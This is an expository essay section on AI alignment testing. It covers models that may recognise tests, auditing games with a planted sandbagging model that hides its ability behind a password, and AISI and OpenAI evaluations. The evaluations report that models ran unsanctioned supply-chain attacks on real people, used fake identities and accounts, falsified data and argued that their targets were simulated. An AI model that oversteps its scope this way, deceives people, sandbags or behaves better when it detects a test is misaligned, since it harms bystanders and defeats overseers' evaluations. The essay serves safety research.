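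Flaws are harder to confirm in AI models than in ordinary software, and repairs are harder to check. An agent attacking Linux either gains full control of the machine or doesn't, and a single test can show whether an old bug has returned. Confirming a jailbreak or checking its fix takes expert judgement and many tries.

AI models have almost the same backlog problem, and repairing them can cause new faults, usually refusals of harmless requests. AI agents also have the security problems of ordinary software. Retraining a model would not have fixed the kernel flaw or the leaked login details in the July attack.

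## When the model under test may be the adversary

Most of the attacks described so far begin with a person who wants something from a model. Developers also test whether a model pursues aims they never intended, a failure that needs no outside attacker and that alignment research tries to prevent. A model with such aims might behave well whenever it recognises a test, in which case the developer would be paying for tests that reveal very little.

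### Whether alignment is a security problem

Engineers usually estimate a risk by counting failures. If a system runs 10,000 times without failing, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.03% of the time, provided the runs resemble real use. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues that this reasoning can fail for AI. It compares a badly built AI to a bridge that looks for the weaknesses that would bring it down and hides them from the engineers. A dozen minor flaws would almost never line up by chance in the one order that causes a disaster, but a capable system searching for that order might find it.

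*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming malice. Suppose developers rely on a false assumption about their safety measures. A system that learns better than people do can discover that the assumption is false, or discover consequences of its being false. The developers want the system to act as if the assumption were true, but training rewards it for acting on what is true. They would then be safer with a system that learned less well, which puts them in the position of a defender facing an opponent.

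Critics reply that the security argument assumes a model with stable, hidden aims. The training process does not itself adapt to the developer's actions, so developers face an adversary only if training has already produced one. Whether training tends to do this is disputed. If it doesn't, a model's failures are closer to ordinary errors, and a low failure rate is good evidence of safety.

The critics are right that hidden aims need evidence of their own. But a model without hidden aims can also fail in ways that aren't random, because searching too hard for a way to finish its task can lead it to gaps in its restrictions.

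The problem is worse if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and never breaks the rule in those. Its measured failure rate will be 0.1%. If a model with the same recognition rate passes 10,000 tests, only about 1,000 of them are evidence of how it behaves in real situations, so the developer can conclude only that the real failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If the model recognises every test of a certain kind, running more of them adds no information about its real behaviour.

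### What each side pays

The developer can return the model to an earlier point in an attack, change one fact, and run it again, which no defender can do with a human intruder. AISI did this after an incident in July 2026. During one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5, the model that Anthropic released with extra safeguards as Fable 5, tried to get malicious code into the software of a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

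Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted Mythos 5 from just before the attack, with another AI system simulating everything it could reach. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work to add evidence that the target was a real person. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. Yet it kept attacking in every run, even with 16 edits. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

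Cheap reruns also expose rare failures, but they can miss very rare ones. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, 3,000 reruns have a 95% chance of showing it, but if it misbehaves once in a million, the chance falls to 0.3%. At that rate, a model that carries out a million tasks a day would have a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once on any given day.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one of the larger replays. The company took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had two models continue each task from the same point. GPT-6 Astra took 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model took an action that the grader judged to be part of a wider misaligned plan. If the replay resembles real work and the grader misses nothing, this result gives 95% confidence that such actions occur in fewer than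 about one task in 18,000.

The model, for its part, can't be priced out. Majumdar and Chavan's deterrence condition, m × u ≥ vr/c, loses most of its meaning here:

- **Cost of effort (c):** The developer pays for the model's computing, so effort costs the model nothing. Deterrence fails, as it does with a human attacker who ignores the price.
- **Gain per day (v):** Nobody knows how to put a value on what a model would gain, or whether "gain" is the right word.
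- **Repair rate (u):** As with a stolen secret, fast repair is no help once the harm is done, for example if a model has copied itself to computers outside the developer's control.

The attacker's search rate, r, is still meaningful, but it rises as models become more capable. The developer's discovery rate, m, matters even more than before, but the number of tests doesn't measure it well if the model behaves differently in tests.

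*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) gives a condition for when an agent will attack that doesn't involve prices, based on the July attack on Hugging Face. The agent's decision depends on how it believes evaluators check its results, whether it can reach the record it would need to alter, and how risky it thinks an attempt is. If the record is impossible to alter, an agent that sees some risk in trying has no reason to attack, under almost any belief. The risk of detection alone is a less reliable deterrent, because agents that watch others attack for days without consequences would learn to discount it.

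### Searching for a planted flaw

To find out whether an audit would catch a misaligned model, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. In 2025, Marks and colleagues proposed the auditing game, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the game harder by adding benign models. Two of its five models were sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. The other three had harmless quirks, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. A team of three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They suspected all three benign models and wrote that they would confidently deploy only Cedar, which was sandbagging. Cedar had learned to imitate a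 weaker model's answers unless the prompt contained a password.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored its ability, which showed that it had been hiding it. But the auditors lost confidence in their one earlier success and ended with two correct verdicts out of five, slightly worse than the average result of tossing a coin. At the $200 an hour assumed earlier, the full 240 hours would cost $48,000.

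Later analysis showed that the same kind of training restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so developers couldn't reliably use it to detect sandbagging. A developer that only wants to know how dangerous a model is may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. The developer can train the model on a correct answer and then measure its ability, which takes much less work than proving concealment.

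Human auditors are scarce and can't repeat a test once they know the answer, which *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives as reasons to automate the work. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI auditor 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools. Each investigation stopped after the auditor had written 25,000 tokens, and the auditor then made ten guesses.

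| Game | Access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Transcripts, prompts, internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models judged correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Training as well | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, basic auditor | Chat only | 25,000 tokens per run | Behaviour found in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Chat, plus a second AI that writes varied prompts | 25,000 tokens per run | 58.0% |

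Access to a model's internals helped less than one might expect. The three best tools used only prompts, and one method that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. Even the 58% comes from a lenient measure, which counted a run as a success if any of its ten guesses was right. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and if there is nothing, all ten guesses would be false accusations.

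*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two benign ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Redwood Research, which studies the risk of misaligned AI, argues that if models often know about an audit and can conceal their aims, developers shouldn't expect to catch them. Tests with planted flaws may also overstate or understate how hard it is to catch flaws that arise on their own. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasons its way to sandbagging could be easier to catch than theirs, or harder if it adapts to the auditors.

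### The GPT-6 Astra simulations

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much a failure rate depends on the test. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding systems. Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. But in AISI's test, Astra behaved much worse than Sol.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's test. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software it relies on. The team wrote 100 scenarios in which a model had a hacking challenge to solve, earlier attempts had failed and internet access happened to be on. They switched off the safeguards against hacking, used other AI systems to simulate the internet and ran each scenario five times.

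GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on outside software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*. Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI chose scenarios likely to provoke such behaviour, so 29.2% doesn't estimate how often Astra would do this in everyday use, but some runs also ended before the model had finished trying.

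Astra completed fewer attacks when its instructions defined the scope more plainly. In the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most in early testing, it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the team added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. In the same scenarios Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. It always received an automated message to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval.

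GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than it looks. Järviniemi and colleagues later ran a similar test on eight models and read their reasoning. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the reasons it gave were mainly practical obstacles, whereas Astra's were mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might have overcome those obstacles.

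None of this shows that a model had a secret, lasting goal. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's reasoning was probably biased towards completing its assigned task, though they call their evidence indirect. The simulations therefore support the critics on secret goals, but they also show models searching for gaps in their instructions.

### When a model recognises the test

AISI's main caveat is that models may notice they are in a simulation. In the later eight-model test, Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model that believes nothing is real may attack more freely than it would outside the test, and the test would then exaggerate the danger. If it suspects an alignment test, it may behave better than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that results can err in either direction.

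In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs and considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2%. Later Anthropic models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer but were much more likely to suspect such a test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement reflects better alignment.

A model's statement that its surroundings are fake doesn't settle the matter either. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it was attacking as simulated. When AISI later asked it about the target, it often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers keep such files too. Every clearly invalid reason it gave supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, and that conclusion allowed it to continue.

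Outside testers face the same difficulty. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra before its release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being under evaluation in about half of Apollo's samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

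It is still uncertain how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% when it didn't. This correlation doesn't establish that suspicion made the model act more safely, because the most obvious hazards may also look the most like tests. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

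Such statements are an incomplete measure, though. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems on a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations with Claude. Experiments that manipulate recognition directly are more informative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one in which strengthening or weakening recognition changed models' behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied by model.

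Developers may therefore learn more by making tests realistic than by running more of them. In an early version of AISI's simulation, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI then gave the simulating system better tools and more chances to correct its mistakes, and the published rate was 29.2%. The two counts may use different definitions of an attack, so realism may not explain the whole rise. If realism explains most of it, thousands more runs of the early version would have made the estimate more precise but still too low.
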